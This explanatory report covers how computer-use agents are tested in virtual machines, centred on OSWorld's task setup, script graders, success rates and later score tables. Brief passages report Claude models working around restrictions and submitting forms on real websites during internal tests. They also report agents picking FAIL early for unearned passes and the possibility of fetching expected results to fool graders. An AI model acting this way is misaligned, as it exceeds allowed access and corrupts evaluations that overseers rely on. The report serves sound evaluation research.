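# Testing computer-use agents in virtual machines: how desktop tasks are run and graded, and what the success rates show

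## Computer-use agents and why they are tested in virtual machines

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by observing the screen and issuing mouse, keyboard or code actions. It is usually built around a large language model that accepts images as well as text. Such agents are attractive because they could in principle operate nearly any desktop program. Nearly all of these programs have a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that people use, while far fewer offer a convenient way for other software to control them.

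Researchers compare computer-use agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Many desktop benchmarks, of which OSWorld is the best known, give the agent a task inside a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the machine's files, settings and application data. The agent's success rate is the share of tasks that pass this check.

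### The loop of observing and acting

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies progress in AI, reviewed every task in the OSWorld benchmark. One task starts with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free program much like PowerPoint, and the whole instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." A person can do this in a few seconds by selecting the two slides in the side panel, choosing the duplicate command from a menu, and saving the file.

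An agent works through a task in a loop. The model receives the instruction and an observation of the computer, which is normally a screenshot of the whole desktop, sometimes an accessibility tree (a structured text list of on-screen elements, like those used by screen readers for blind people), and sometimes both. It replies with an action. In OSWorld, an action is a short piece of Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys, such as click(300, 540), which clicks at that point on the screen (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, *OSWORLD*, 2024). The action changes the screen, and the model receives the new screen as its next observation.

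To duplicate the last two slides, the agent might click the second-to-last thumbnail, hold Shift and click the last one, open the Slide menu, choose the duplicate command and press Ctrl+S. If Impress then displays a question about the file format, it appears in the next screenshot and the agent has to respond to it. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when it reaches a limit.

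Xie and colleagues treat the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The computer is in a state s. The agent receives an observation o, which reveals only part of s, and picks an action a. The computer then moves to a new state that depends on s and a, and at the end of the run the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1. Partial observation matters for grading because a screenshot of Impress can show two extra slides that are missing from the file on the disk, which is what the user will open later.

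The harness is the program that links the model to the virtual machine. It supplies observations, executes actions and enforces limits. A step is one round of observing and acting, and a trajectory is the ordered record of a run's observations, reasoning and actions. Step limits vary. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in their experiments, while *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) allows 50. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of legacy workflows on Windows, sets a time limit of 900 seconds. Comparing step counts across benchmarks is risky because some harnesses let a model send several actions in one reply, so a single step could cover most of the slide task.

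A harness can also do things the agent can't. In the experiments in *Task-State Governance* (2026), the harness can reset the machine, read its internal state and inject events, while the agent's side can only see the pixels on the screen and send ordinary input gestures. This separation prevents the agent from accessing the means of grading.

The harness can also change how a model works. *StateAct* (2026) runs one model, Claude Opus 4.8, under a conventional computer-use harness and under a new one, in which the model mostly reads and edits the applications' stored data with code. Under the new harness, only 28 of 108 tasks used the component that operates the GUI. A success rate therefore describes a model and a harness together, and two scores for the same model may come from quite different ways of using a computer.

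### Virtual machines and snapshots

A virtual machine (VM) has its own operating system, disk and screen, all simulated in software and isolated from the physical machine that hosts it. A tester can save the VM's state as a snapshot and restore it before each run.

If a researcher ran the slide task on an ordinary laptop, the first attempt would add two slides, and the second would start from a presentation that already had them, perhaps with a leftover dialog box on the screen. The two attempts would no longer be at the same task. Restoring a saved state removes this problem. *LegacyWorld* starts every run in a fresh Windows VM from a fixed base image, stores all changes in a temporary layer on top of that image, and discards the layer after grading. *ProSoftArena* (2026), which tests agents in professional software, also uses a setup script. For one Adobe Illustrator task, the script downloads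 a blank drawing into the VM and opens it, so every agent begins with the same file on the screen.

Isolation also limits the damage an agent can do. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard can delete a folder or break a configuration file, and Xie and colleagues cite protecting the host from irreversible damage as a reason for using VMs. If the damage happens inside a VM, the tester can restore the snapshot and continue.

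VMs also speed up testing because several can run side by side on one host, which modern evaluations need. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* tests five agents on 100 tasks in each round, for 2,500 runs in all. If each run took ten minutes, doing them one after another would take more than seventeen days.

A VM protects its host but not the live websites it can reach. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI company Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after its Claude models had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on real sites. Live websites also make it harder to start every run from the same state, because a VM snapshot can't restore them. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data from the internet, so their difficulty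 can change even if nobody edits the benchmark.

### Matching actions, asking a judge, checking the result

An older approach to grading needs no running computer. For each of its about 2,000 web tasks, Mind2Web stores the pages a person visited and the actions they took. The agent receives a stored page and predicts the next action, and the grader compares the prediction with the recording. A step is correct if the agent picks the right element on the page and the right operation, including any text to type. A task succeeds only if every step matches, as *AdaptAgent* (2024) states. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls this completion under an offline evaluation, since no live browser is involved.

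Action matching takes few resources, is exactly repeatable, and shows at which step an agent went wrong. However, it can fail an agent that completes the task correctly, because most computer tasks have more than one solution. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) points out that Mind2Web accepts a single path for each task, even where several would work. For its task "Rent the cheapest SUV starting today", an agent could filter for SUVs and sort by price in either order and arrive at the same car. In the slides example, the person used the menu command, so action matching fails an agent that right-clicks or copies and pastes, even though the finished presentations are identical.

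The penalty grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake but, at each step, has a 10% chance of choosing a valid action other than the recorded one. It would match the whole recording of a ten-step task only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so its score would not distinguish it from an agent that gets most tasks wrong.

That example is made up, but there is some evidence for the effect. *ScribeAgent* (2024) re-scored its own agent on Mind2Web with a refined evaluation, which for one setting compared an element's tag and text as well as its identifier. Task success and element accuracy rose by 8% on average. This helps when the same button has two identifiers, but not when an agent takes the steps in a different order, so matching probably lowers scores by more than this.

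The rule can be softened. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* adds alternative valid actions to the Mind2Web recordings, though such a list can hardly be complete for open-ended work. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) has a language model decide whether an agent's actions are equivalent to a person's, and it also counts recoveries, where an agent strays from the human path and later rejoins it. Used this way, matching seems more useful for diagnosing how an agent works than for judging whether it succeeded.

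Another option is to ask a judge. A person looking at the finished presentation can see whether the last two slides appear twice, however the agent did the task, and can also assess qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as whether a chart is readable. But at two minutes each, the 2,500 runs above would take one person more than 80 hours to review. People also disagree. When two reviewers at Epoch AI looked at an OSWorld task about aligning text boxes on slides, one found it ambiguous whether "align" referred to the text or the box, while the other thought it more naturally meant the text.

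A language model can do the judging faster and more cheaply. But if it works from screenshots, it has the same partial view as the agent, and an unsaved presentation can look just like a saved one. *Task-State Governance* includes a model in its agent that reads fresh screenshots to verify progress, but bases the experiment's results on conditions that a program can check.

OSWorld and the benchmarks modelled on it use execution-based evaluation, in which a script checks the final state. For the slide task, the script might open the saved file, count the slides, and compare the last two with the two before them. In *ProSoftArena*'s Illustrator task, the harness brings the program's window to the front, forces it to save the drawing, copies the file out of the VM and runs a checking function written for that task. How the agent reached the final state does not affect the score. Epoch AI notes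 that OSWorld does not penalise a model for unexpected actions, even if it edits a spreadsheet with a Python script where a person would use the mouse.

Grading the final state removes the main unfairness of action matching, and the same state always gets the same grade. However, someone has to define success in advance. A grader that checks only the last four slides of a presentation would pass it even if the agent had accidentally emptied slide 3. A grader could also fail a good result that its author had not foreseen. *LegacyWorld* records the relevant state before and after each run, which gives its graders a baseline for comparison.

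Benchmark designers also have to decide whether an agent must save its work to pass. *OpenComputer* (2026), another benchmark with script-based graders, attempts a final save after the agent stops, in applications where saving matters. This is reasonable if the aim is to test editing, but an agent that forgets to save can still pass, even though its user might have lost the work.

### What a success rate counts

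Many tasks have several conditions, so a benchmark needs a rule for scoring an agent that meets only some of them. Binary completion is the share of tasks on which the agent meets every required condition. A partial score is the average share of credit the agent earns per task, including unfinished tasks. *OpenComputer* reports both a success rate and an average reward, where the reward for a task is the fraction of its checks that pass.

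An agent's partial score can be much higher than its binary completion rate. On ten tasks with five checks each, an agent that passes four checks on every task has a partial score of 80% and a binary completion rate of zero. An agent that finishes eight tasks and passes no checks on the other two scores 80% on both measures. The second agent is far more useful to someone who wants finished work.

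Partial scores are still useful on hard benchmarks, where most agents complete almost nothing and are hard to distinguish by binary scores. But partial scores depend on how the author divides the task into checks. If one check for the slide task is that the file still opens and another is that the original slides are unchanged, an agent that does nothing passes both.

Neither measure separates capability, which is whether an agent can succeed at a task, from reliability, which is whether it succeeds every time without doing damage along the way. For example, two agents might each score 80% on 100 tasks, with one run per task, where one always completes the same 80 tasks and the other has an 80% chance on every task. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second may fail at any task, including one it completed yesterday. *LegacyWorld* includes a single run per task for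 each version of its prompts, which is not enough to distinguish these agents. Distinguishing them takes repeated runs, which researchers summarise as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

Damage is harder to capture because it may not affect the conditions that a grader checks. An agent might duplicate the slides correctly but also close another document without saving it. Failed attempts also differ in how much damage they do. *LegacyWorld* gives agents an explicit way to stop safely when the interface is not as expected. If grading records only whether the task was completed, an agent that stops and leaves everything intact gets the same zero as one that continues and corrupts the file.

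## OSWorld: how a task is set up, run and graded

OSWorld consists of 369 tasks and the software that runs and grades them. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three other institutions released it in April 2024, and a repaired version followed in July 2025, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The tasks run on Ubuntu, an operating system based on Linux. They use the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird e-mail program, the VLC media player, the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, and LibreOffice's programs for documents (Writer), spreadsheets (Calc) and presentations (Impress). Of these tasks, 101 involve more than one application.

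Xie and colleagues took most of the single-application tasks from sources of software help such as Reddit, Stack Overflow, YouTube and official manuals. Some instructions still read like forum posts. In one, a user who has closed the slide panel in Impress writes "idk how to get it back please help". Tasks that span several applications were hard to find online, so the team devised many themselves. They also adapted 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks, including Mind2Web.

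### The formal model

In the published version of their paper, Xie and colleagues add an explicit goal to the partially observable Markov decision process. The main parts of the model are:

- S, the set of possible states of the computer, including everything that does not appear on the screen.
- O, the set of observations the agent can receive, and Ω, the function that determines which one it receives.
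- A, the set of actions.
- T: S × A → S, the transition function, which gives the computer's next state after an action.
- G, the set of goals, which in OSWorld are the written instructions.
- r: S × A × G → [0, 1], the reward function.

The full definition also includes probability distributions over starting states (ρ₀) and goals (p_g), a function φ that maps observations to goals, and a discount factor γ, which reinforcement learning uses to give later rewards less weight. These elements matter more for training agents than for grading them.

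An action a_t at step t moves the computer from state s_t to s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t). The agent receives a reward only at the final step. The reward is 1 if the agent has achieved the goal, a fraction if it has achieved only part of it, and 0 otherwise.

The reward depends on the goal because the same spreadsheet can be right for one instruction and wrong for another. It depends on the agent's action as well as the computer's state because some tasks are impossible. Those tasks produce no result to check in the computer, so the agent earns the reward by taking the action that declares the task impossible.

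The transition function gives exactly one next state for each state and action. On a real desktop, a click on a menu can fail because the program is still loading, so the model fits only if the "state" includes such details, which the agent mostly can't see. The reward function, r, leaves out even more detail, since no single formula can check both a spreadsheet and a browser setting. In practice, r is a different script, or a differently configured one, for each task.

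### Setting up the bookkeeping task

In one multi-application task, a user asks the agent to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet with recent expenses, using images of the receipts. Everything specific to the task is in a configuration file. This is a structured text file that mainly contains the instruction, the set-up commands and the description of the grader.

A program on the host machine reads this file, starts a VM, restores a snapshot and carries out the set-up commands in order. A download command makes the host fetch the spreadsheet, my_bookkeeping.xlsx, and the receipts (receipt_0.jpeg and so on), then send them to the VM's desktop over a local network connection. An open command opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc. The agent receives the instruction and its first view of the screen only after these commands have run.

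The VM needs a service to receive the host's commands, and OSWorld's *Server setup* describes one that starts automatically when the VM boots. Anyone who builds their own VM image also has to keep the expected username and password or change the configuration files to match. In the 2024 experiments, the prompt included this password so that the agent could act as the computer's administrator.

OSWorld sets up each task by loading a shared snapshot and running a short list of commands that put the files in place and open the right windows. Xie and colleagues rejected storing a separate snapshot for every task because each would take up gigabytes, mostly to record hardware details that have nothing to do with the task. The list of commands is far smaller, and anyone can read it to see how a task begins. The 369 tasks have 302 distinct starting states.

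Many tasks are designed to start partway through a piece of work, because people often want help when a document is already open or a program has just crashed. For example, a set-up script might turn an open presentation to its fifth page before the agent takes over. Writing and testing the set-up took about an hour per task.

With this design, set-up can fail because of a failed download, which would not happen with a snapshot. Eight tasks use Google Drive, and their set-up can break when the VM's internet address changes. The project's site therefore lets testers leave out these eight, so some published OSWorld scores cover 361 tasks and others cover all 369.

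### What the agent can do

To complete the bookkeeping task, the agent has to open the receipts, read the dates and amounts, and enter them in the right cells. Its Python code calls pyautogui, a library for moving the pointer, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing text and pressing key combinations.

One reply can contain several of these calls, and also a loop, so an agent could fill a whole column in one step. Variables do not carry over from one reply to the next. The prompt also included an instruction to pause briefly between commands so the computer could keep up.

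Xie and colleagues chose such general actions because earlier web benchmarks left some out. An agent that can only click and type can't right-click, or hold Ctrl to select several items. But general actions require the agent to be precise. To press a button, it has to give the button's coordinates on a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, and the code still runs if they are wrong.

General actions also let an agent bypass the graphical interface by opening a terminal and typing commands. One task asks the agent to use GIMP to cut a two-second section out of a video. OpenAI's GPT-4V used the command-line program ffmpeg instead. A grader that examines only the finished video could not detect this.

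The last three actions are special ones called WAIT, DONE and FAIL. WAIT leaves the computer alone for a moment, for example while a page loads. The agent ends the run by choosing DONE if it considers the task finished, or FAIL if it considers the task impossible. On an ordinary task, the agent gets no credit just for choosing DONE. It gets 0 if it stops with an empty spreadsheet, but it can still pass if it reaches the step limit after entering everything correctly.

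### Grading the spreadsheet

When the agent stops, the harness turns to the grader's part of the configuration file. Grading has three stages: post-processing, retrieval and comparison.

Post-processing prepares the computer for inspection. In the bookkeeping task, the harness finds the Calc window by its title, brings it to the front and saves the spreadsheet, so an agent that doesn't save its work can still pass, as in *OpenComputer*.

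Functions called getters then collect the evidence. One copies my_bookkeeping.xlsx out of the VM, and another downloads my_bookkeeping_gold.xlsx, a reference file with the correct entries. Both getters depend on fixed names and locations, so if an agent saved a correct spreadsheet under a new name, the grader would retrieve the old file.

Finally, a metric function called compare_table checks the evidence. Its options specify the worksheets to compare and list ranges of cells, beginning with A1:A8. The comparison rule has the type "sheet_fuzzy", so it probably allows small differences. The function returns the reward, a number between 0 and 1.

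Writing a grader mainly requires judgement about which cells to check and which rules to apply. If the grader checks too few cells, an agent can enter an amount in the wrong row and still pass. An agent can also fail for writing "taxi" where the reference file has "cab" if the grader checks a column of descriptions with too strict a rule.

Because retrieval and comparison are separate, task writers can combine existing functions and write new ones only where necessary. Xie and colleagues used 134 unique evaluation functions for OSWorld's 369 tasks. By their count, WebArena, an earlier benchmark with 812 web tasks, has five. OSWorld has more because its tasks produce many kinds of result. The larger number does not by itself make the grading more accurate, since each function could contain a mistake.

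The evidence takes a different form in almost every application:

- For LibreOffice, the graders read the saved document, spreadsheet or presentation with standard Python libraries. Where a library doesn't support some property, they read the file's underlying XML code.
- For Chrome, they connect to the running browser through Playwright, a tool for browser automation.
- VLC has a built-in web interface that reports what the player is doing.
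- For some VS Code tasks, the authors had to write their own extension to get at the editor's internal settings.
- Thunderbird keeps its data in a profile folder, and the graders need a decryption tool to read the account details stored there.
- For GIMP, they compare image files or read the program's configuration.

Each grader took about two hours to write and examine. Its author tried it on invented test cases, and then two other authors attempted the task to find unclear instructions, crashes and wrong verdicts. The team also fixed problems found during the experiments. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that more time and more deliberate attempts to fool the graders would reduce errors further, and later studies found and measured such errors.

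### Cookies, worksheets and e-mail recipients

Three published examples show how much the kind of evidence matters. In the first, a user wants to remove every cookie that Amazon has stored in the browser. (A cookie is a small piece of data that a website saves to recognise a visitor.) The getter reads Chrome's cookie data, and the metric function checks that no cookies remain for the domain .amazon.com.

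This grader needs no reference file and accepts any method of deletion. However, the simplified script that Xie and colleagues print checks only that the target site's cookies are gone, so an agent that erased all browsing data would pass. The user would then have to log in again on every other site.

Another user wants to rename a worksheet "LARS Resources", copy it, place the copy before Sheet 2, and add "(Backup)" to the copy's name. The grader uses compare_table, as in the bookkeeping task, but with different rules. One rule compares the worksheets' names with those in a reference file, and another compares their data. This guards against accidental damage better than the cookie check does. If the agent deleted a column from a sheet that the rules cover, the data would no longer match and the run would fail.

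In the third example, a user has drafted an e-mail reminder to people who haven't paid their tuition fees. The agent has to look up their addresses in a payment record and add them as recipients. The user hasn't asked the agent to send the message, so the grader checks Thunderbird's open compose window. It retrieves the accessibility tree, finds the "To" field, and looks for the expected addresses.

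Timing matters much more here than when grading a file. If an agent entered every address correctly but then saved the draft and closed the window, the grader would have nothing to check. The grader also relies on the internal names of Thunderbird's toolbar and labels, so an update to the program could break it even if the window looked the same. The fixed VM image protects against this by keeping the software at one version.

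All three scripts mainly check whether the agent did what the user asked. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their graders do little to check for unnecessary damage, and say they found no efficient way to detect side effects in a system as complex as a computer. They observed no harmful behaviour in their experiments, which they attribute to the agents' limited abilities.

### Graders that fetch live values

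Some tasks, such as recording how many citations a researcher's paper has, have answers that change over time, so a reference file would soon be out of date. Xie and colleagues explain that for these tasks, the getter includes a script that retrieves the current value from the website during grading. The metric function then compares this value with the agent's answer.

This keeps the task usable for longer, but makes grading depend on the website instead of a reference file. If the site changes its layout or blocks automated visitors, the script may find no value or the wrong one. The number could also change between the agent's reading and the grader's, although the gap is short enough that this should be rare for something like citations.

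### Impossible tasks

Thirty of the 369 tasks have no solution, because the user asks for a feature that the software has dropped or never had. Xie and colleagues included them because real users make such requests. An agent earns the full reward on these tasks by choosing FAIL.

It is sensible to test whether agents recognize impossible tasks, since a clear refusal is better for the user than random changes to the settings. But FAIL is weak evidence that the agent understood the problem, because an agent that gives up immediately gets the same reward as one that searches every menu first.

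An agent that chose FAIL at the start of every task would score 8.1%, because 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible. In GIMP, where 10 of the 26 tasks are impossible, it would score 38%.

The prompt discouraged this by instructing models not to choose FAIL easily and to try their best. Even so, Google's Gemini Pro model often gave up too soon when screenshots were its only input, and Xie and colleagues note that this produced some unearned passes on impossible tasks. In the one configuration they analysed in detail, GPT-4V passed 5 of the 30 impossible tasks (16.67%).

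### The first results, in 2024

The first experiment tested the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, and several open-weight models, including Mixtral and Llama 3. Each run had a limit of 15 steps and 30 minutes. The model saw its three most recent observations and actions.

Xie and colleagues compared four kinds of input: the accessibility tree alone, a screenshot alone, both together, and Set-of-Mark, which draws numbered boxes around the elements in a screenshot so that the model can give a number instead of coordinates. Some models could not handle every format, and the main results cover 26 combinations of model and input.

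Success rates ranged from 0.99% for CogAgent, a small vision model, to 12.24% for GPT-4. Of the 26 combinations, 21 scored below the 8.1% that an agent could get by always choosing FAIL. For most of these models, the overall score is therefore a very poor measure of their ability to use a computer.

GPT-4 achieved the best result using only the accessibility tree, without seeing the screen. Adding the tree to screenshots raised GPT-4V's score from 5.26% to 12.17%. The tree probably helps because it lists the position of each element, which a model working from a screenshot has to estimate. More than 75% of the 550 failed runs the team examined included inaccurate clicks. Agents often described a sound plan in their code comments but then clicked in the wrong place.

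The team estimated that a full run with GPT-4V cost about $100 and took 10 hours with screenshots alone, compared with $500 and 30 hours when the input included the accessibility tree.

| Application | Tasks | Impossible tasks | Best agent score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 5 | 41.67% | 75.00% |
| Calc | 47 | 1 | 8.51% | 61.70% |
| Impress | 47 | 0 | 13.16% | 80.85% |
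| Writer | 23 | 1 | 21.73% | 73.91% |
| VLC | 17 | 3 | 24.18% | 70.59% |
| Thunderbird | 15 | 1 | 33.33% | 46.67% |
| Chrome | 46 | 3 | 26.09% | 78.26% |
| VS Code | 23 | 5 | 30.43% | 73.91% |
| GIMP | 26 | 10 | 23.08% | 73.08% |
| Several applications | 101 | 1 | 7.56% | 73.27% |

Each row of the table shows the best score from any combination of model and input, so no single agent achieved all of these scores. Agents were strongest on operating-system tasks, many of which they could solve by typing a command. They were weak on spreadsheets, where they had to click small cells, and weakest on tasks that involved several applications. The paper's text gives 6.57% as the highest score on these, but its results table gives 7.56%, for GPT-4o with the accessibility tree. By either figure, the best agent completed only about seven of the 101 tasks.

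These "success rates" are average rewards, so they can include partial credit. For example, a score of 12.24% corresponds to 45.2 tasks. The effect is small. Several models scored 0.39% on the 47 Impress tasks, less than a fifth of one task.

Xie and colleagues considered 15 steps enough for most tasks, but the limit stopped some agents that were making progress. In one Calc task, GPT-4V had to fill 21 cells with the host cities of three machine learning conferences over seven years. It entered one city per step and was at the fifteenth cell when its steps ran out. Since a single reply can hold many actions, an agent that entered several cities per reply could have finished within the limit. Success under the limit therefore depends partly on how many actions an agent puts in each reply.

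Small changes to the screen also made the agent fail more often. The team took 28 tasks on which the agent did relatively well, with a success rate of 50.79%, and changed only the windows, by moving them, shrinking them, or covering the screen with unrelated programs. The success rate fell to between 15% and 37%, depending on the change. The sample is small, but the drop is large, and none of the changes would give a person much trouble.

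Agents have since passed the human baseline on the repaired tasks, so these results are of historical interest, but the paper's human baseline is still in use.

### The human baseline

People correctly completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%). The participants were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or used the software before. Xie and colleagues do not say how many took part. The median time per task was 111.94 seconds, but many tasks took 15 minutes or more.

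For comparison, the team had people do 100 WebArena tasks under the same conditions, and they completed 88% in a median time of about 35 seconds. OSWorld's tasks were therefore harder for people and took them longer.

These students probably know more about computers than most office workers, but less about Thunderbird or GIMP than people who use those programs every day. An agent that scores above 72% has done better than capable beginners, but not necessarily better than experienced users, who would presumably have scored higher than the students. The agent may also have had an advantage over the students, since many of the tasks come from public tutorials and forum posts, and the solutions could well have been in the language model's training data.

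Xie and colleagues describe human performance as consistent because people completed around 70% of tasks in each of five broad categories, but the results for single applications vary more, from 46.67% in Thunderbird to 80.85% in Impress. Thunderbird has only 15 tasks, so chance failures on a few of them could account for much of the gap. Still, the students' difficulties in Thunderbird suggest that some of their overall 28% failure rate came from unfamiliarity with the software and could disappear with a little practice.

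The team also used the students' times to sort the tasks by difficulty. People completed 84.91% of tasks that took under a minute, 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes, and 49.57% of the longer ones. GPT-4V with Set-of-Mark completed 16.78%, 13.12% and 4.59% of the tasks in the same groups. A person who gets stuck on a task also takes longer over it, so some tasks are probably in the slowest group because the student was failing. That would lower the human score for that group even if its tasks were no harder than the rest.

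## OSWorld-Verified: repaired tasks and scores above the human baseline

By mid-2025, users had reported about 300 problems with OSWorld's tasks and graders, many of them from companies that train computer-use agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, had about ten people work on repairs for roughly two months and released the result in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified. The team had already spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before it first released OSWorld. It concluded that reliable grading takes far more work than it had expected.

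The repaired tasks replaced the old ones in the same place, and many people still call the benchmark "OSWorld". Scores published under that name since July 2025 therefore usually come from the repaired version.

### Faults in the original tasks

Some faults appeared because websites changed. Speedtest.net removed a button for exporting results that one task depended on. The car-rental site Budget.com began showing CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. Other sites blocked certain network addresses or countries, so the same agent could pass in one place and fail in another.

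Timing caused other failures. In one task, the user asks the agent to paste a screenshot into a Writer document at the cursor. The set-up script presses the Down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If Writer is still loading, the key presses have no effect and the agent starts from the wrong position. This is more likely on a slow computer, and XLANG Lab found that scores depended partly on the speed of the tester's machine.

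Many graders were too strict because their authors had not thought of every valid result. In one task, the user wants double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. A person could reasonably change the spacing of the empty line between them or leave it alone, but the reference file allowed only one of these. In another task, the user asks to join two CSV files but doesn't say what to do with the second file's header row.

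A few tasks that OSWorld had marked as impossible turned out to have solutions. For example, VS Code has no built-in setting for a certain change to its background, but an extension can make it. On a task like this, the original grader failed an agent that did the work and passed one that gave up.

### What the July 2025 revision changed

XLANG Lab mainly changed the graders. It says it edited instructions only where necessary, to keep scores as consistent as possible with earlier ones. The new graders ignore harmless differences, such as a dollar sign in a column of prices, and accept a range of shades when a user asks for a purple background. Where an instruction has several reasonable readings, some graders now check the result against several reference files and give full marks for matching any of them. The function that compares Word documents can now return a fraction instead of only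 0 or 1, so an average "success rate" may include slightly more partial credit than before.

For web tasks, the team made some graders check a page's address, which changes less often than its code. It swapped sites that blocked agents for similar ones, moved booking dates further ahead, and flagged tasks that were likely to break again. The set-up scripts now wait for a program to open before they send it keystrokes. The team also moved the task files off Google Drive, which had sometimes blocked all downloads when too many people fetched them.

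The revision also made testing much faster. At first, testers ran the virtual machines on their own computers, where a full run could take more than ten hours. In 2024 the team added a way to run 8 or 16 machines on one server. With the new version, testers can rent up to 50 machines at once from Amazon's cloud service, so each machine handles seven or eight tasks and a full run takes less than an hour. Using the same rented hardware also removes some of the differences between testers' setups. LibreOffice initially took a minute to open on a newly started cloud machine, until the team halved the size of the disk image and adjusted the disk's speed.

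### How the maintainers verify a score

Before 2025, anyone could run OSWorld privately and publish a score. XLANG Lab reports that some testers had changed tasks in their own copies, in some cases to get higher scores, and that few had any reason to send their corrections back. It therefore set up a separate table of verified results. Developers who want to be listed normally let the maintainers run the agent on the maintainers' machines, allow them to publish the agent's code, and supply a report on how it works. The model can stay private. A "trusted institution" can instead send its monitoring data and trajectories.

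Verification makes it much harder to alter the tasks or pick a lucky run. It can't rule out grading errors, or that a model's training data included the tasks, since the tasks and reference files are public. Epoch AI points out that an agent with internet access could download the expected result during a run, though it knew of no case where this had happened.

The table lists three types of agent, which Xie and colleagues define on the project's site. A general model has broad abilities and uses a computer when prompted to. A specialised model is trained specifically for computer use. An agentic framework combines one or more models in a workflow, commonly with one model to plan and another to find the right place to click.

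A framework can add a lot to a model's score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table from 7 August 2026, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone at 72.1% in March 2026 and a framework called Pointer Agent, using the same model, at 81.5% in May. Each result comes from a single run with a limit of 100 steps, but Pointer Agent could also act by running code. The score for the model alone is more useful to someone choosing a model, and the framework's score to someone buying a finished product.

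### Scores from July 2025 to late 2026

The table below combines official results from Yutori's copy with results that companies published themselves. Most of the self-published results come from Steel.dev's list, last checked in October 2026, which includes notes on how each company ran its test. "Code" means that the agent had a separate channel for running code. "None" means that it had neither that channel nor the accessibility tree.

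| System | Date | Score | Step limit | Runs | Extra tools | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | July 2025 | 43.9% | 50 | 1 | None | Official table |
| CoACT-1 (framework) | August 2025 | 60.8% | 150 | 1 | Code | Official table |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% | 100 | 1 | None | Official table |
| Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (framework) | December 2025 | 72.6% | 100 | 1, best of ten attempts per task | Code | Official table |
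| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 75.0% | Not given | Not given | Not given | OpenAI |
| Holo3-35B-A3B (specialised) | April 2026 | 80.4% | 100 | 2 | None | Official table |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 83.4% | 100 | Several | Zoom | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview, re-run | June 2026 | 85.4% | 100 | 5 | Zoom | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | 85.0% | 100 | 5 | Zoom | Anthropic |
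| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 80.7% | 100 | 1 | None | Official table |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent (framework) | July 2026 | 90.2% | 100 | 1 | Code | Official table |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 83.4% | 100 | 1 | None | Official table |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% | 100 | 1 | None | Official table |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 86.1% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Alibaba |
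| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 82.0% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Xiaomi |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 78.7% by June 2026, according to R&D World (2026). Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.4%, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Neither source gives the step limit or the number of runs.

The best official score among models without extra tools nearly doubled in a year, from 43.9% to 86.0%. Developers have also begun moving to the successor benchmark, OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, gives a score on OSWorld 2.0 but none on OSWorld-Verified.

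Small differences in the table mean much less than the overall trend, partly because harnesses changed. In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic says it fixed a bug in its harness's tool for zooming in on part of the screen and raised the limit on how much the model can write per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text). When Anthropic then re-ran Mythos Preview, the score rose from 79.6% to 85.4%, and the company found that it had been under-reporting that model's ability.

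The same changes account for most of the apparent improvement from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. LLM Stats lists Opus 4.7 at 78.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, a gain of 5.4 points. But Vellum, citing Anthropic's system card, gives 82.8% for Opus 4.7 on the revised harness. With both models on that harness, the gain was 0.6 points, or about two tasks.

The step limit can matter even more. In the official table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, in one run each and without extra tools. Most of that gain came between 15 and 50 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly worse with 100 steps (41.4%) than with 50 (43.9%).

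That drop is probably chance, and chance could also explain other small gaps in the table, because most entries rest on a single run. The official table lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for these entries only because there was no second run to compare. Agent S3 gives a better idea of the variation. With GPT-5 and one attempt per task, it averaged 62.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If Fable 5 and Opus 5 vary as much, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so the 2.6-point difference between them could be chance.

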